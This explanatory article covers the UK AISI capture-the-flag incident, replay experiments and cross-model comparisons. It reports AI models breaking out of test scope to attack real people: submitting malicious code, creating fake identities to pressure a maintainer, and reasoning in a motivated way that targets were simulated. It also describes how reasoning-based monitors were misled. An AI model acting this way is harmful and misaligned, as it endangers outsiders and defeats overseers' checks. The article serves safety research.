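In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on a real internet connection and disabled the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

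In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that the institute found no real-world harm.

The institute accepted that its setup had contributed. Cyber Daily reports that it had configured the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more transgressive ideas. It also hadn't told them to stay off the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute still wasn't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

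The obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. It really was in a test, part of its surroundings was simulated, and it called the people it targeted "personas". If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its error would be much like Gemini 3's, and telling it that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise should have stopped the attack.

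### Correcting the frame

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tried this in a replay, starting from the summary that compaction had produced just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. A simulator answered all the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

The original summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people. This was context poisoning, because the model's guess had become part of its record. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, the internet connection was live, the maintainer was not an authorised target, and the attack wouldn't lead to the flag. For each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns and separately asked it about the maintainer.

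With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This suggests the model was reading the summary and could act on it. The order had a large effect, unlike facts about the maintainer, which had none. However, the new section also told the model to undo its earlier actions, which may have helped.

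These results rule out the simplest version of the frame explanation, in which the model lacked the information that its target was real. The frame may still have kept the model from using that information. A direct question about harm prompts a model to address it, whereas a model in the middle of an exercise may never do so. Across the models in the replay, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with impossible requests, where models could identify the crucial fact when asked about it separately but didn't act on it.

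The edited summary also still described the attack as unfinished and listed the next steps, so some of the persistence may come from a model's tendency to continue what is in its context.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons for thinking otherwise. They identified 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid, including these:

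| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for Claude | 90% | Human developers who use Claude have one too |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers mention them |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | It assumes that the attack is the solution |
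| A real exercise would never allow an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that the exercise allows this attack |

An instruction file is about as likely to appear in a real developer's project as in a fake one, so by Bayes' rule, finding it should barely change the model's belief about whether the project is real. The argument that there must be a solution also fails because the exercise had no apparent solution.

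In about 2% of answers, Mythos 5 cited its own contributions to the project as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This is the error from the two-box problem, in which a model draws a conclusion from its own choice that the choice can't support.

All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and would find more fault with arguments for the wrong answer. Their comparison between models is better evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

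Järviniemi and colleagues also put the same questions to Mythos 5 after every turn of the attack, with all 16 clarifications in place. The longer the model had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what the model had seen in those runs. It judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and supported a link in one.

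Mythos 5's answers mostly moved against the evidence, which a strong starting belief can't explain. In the screenshot example, the model underestimates how likely 2025 is, but its belief still moves in the right direction. Self-delusion could reverse the direction, because each new step looks like the work of someone who has checked the target. Järviniemi and colleagues favor *motivated reasoning*, in which the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. Nobody has run an experiment that distinguishes these two explanations.

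### What Anthropic concluded

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and said that Claude had apparently mistaken the targets for part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a September report on these cases and a fourth, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

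In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from an incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the incident to read the results as coming from a real system. The tool results were therefore not especially misleading in themselves, and something in the long context or the task had changed how the model read them.

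The models in the three cases disclosed in July also had different beliefs about their targets:

- Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not this was true.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it kept going.
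- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

Opus 4.7 attacked without believing that its target was simulated, so this belief can't be necessary for such an attack. But it was mistaken about what it was allowed to do. When Anthropic corrected this mistake by adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

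The prompts in those cases falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, so Claude had a better excuse than Mythos 5 did in the institute's test. In October, Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities in that test "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

The source of the biased reasoning is still unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks. However, they had no access to the training process, and Anthropic's findings only partly fit their idea. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

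### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and looked at the reasons models gave for not going ahead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
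|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also recognized much more often that the exercise might be a test of their behavior. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues write that they can't confidently attribute the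 improvement to training.

Suspecting a test can make a model more willing to attack, because it thinks the target isn't real, or less willing, because it thinks someone is checking its behavior. In Anthropic's own simulated version of a Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In 89% of the institute's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it was also right. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weak evidence of what it would do to a target it thought was real.

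GPT-5.5 scored 0%, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so the score is weak evidence of restraint. In the replay, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 both frequently continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, even though they said when asked that it would harm real people. The replay counted preparations as well as completed attacks, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests a model may continue an attack it finds in its context even if it would rarely get that far by itself.

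### Acting without knowing what is real

Even a sincere belief in the simulation would have been a poor reason to attack. If a model is 95% sure that a person is simulated, and its confidence is accurate, one in twenty such attacks will hit a real person. If the model holds back and the person is simulated, the only loss is a failed exercise. The model can therefore judge the action as if its surroundings were real, without having to find out whether they are, which may be impossible from text alone.

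Models sometimes also suspect they are in a simulation when doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model did so in 0.76% of the company's internal coding traffic. They advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

Other protections work outside the model. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and it is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its September report, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behavior.
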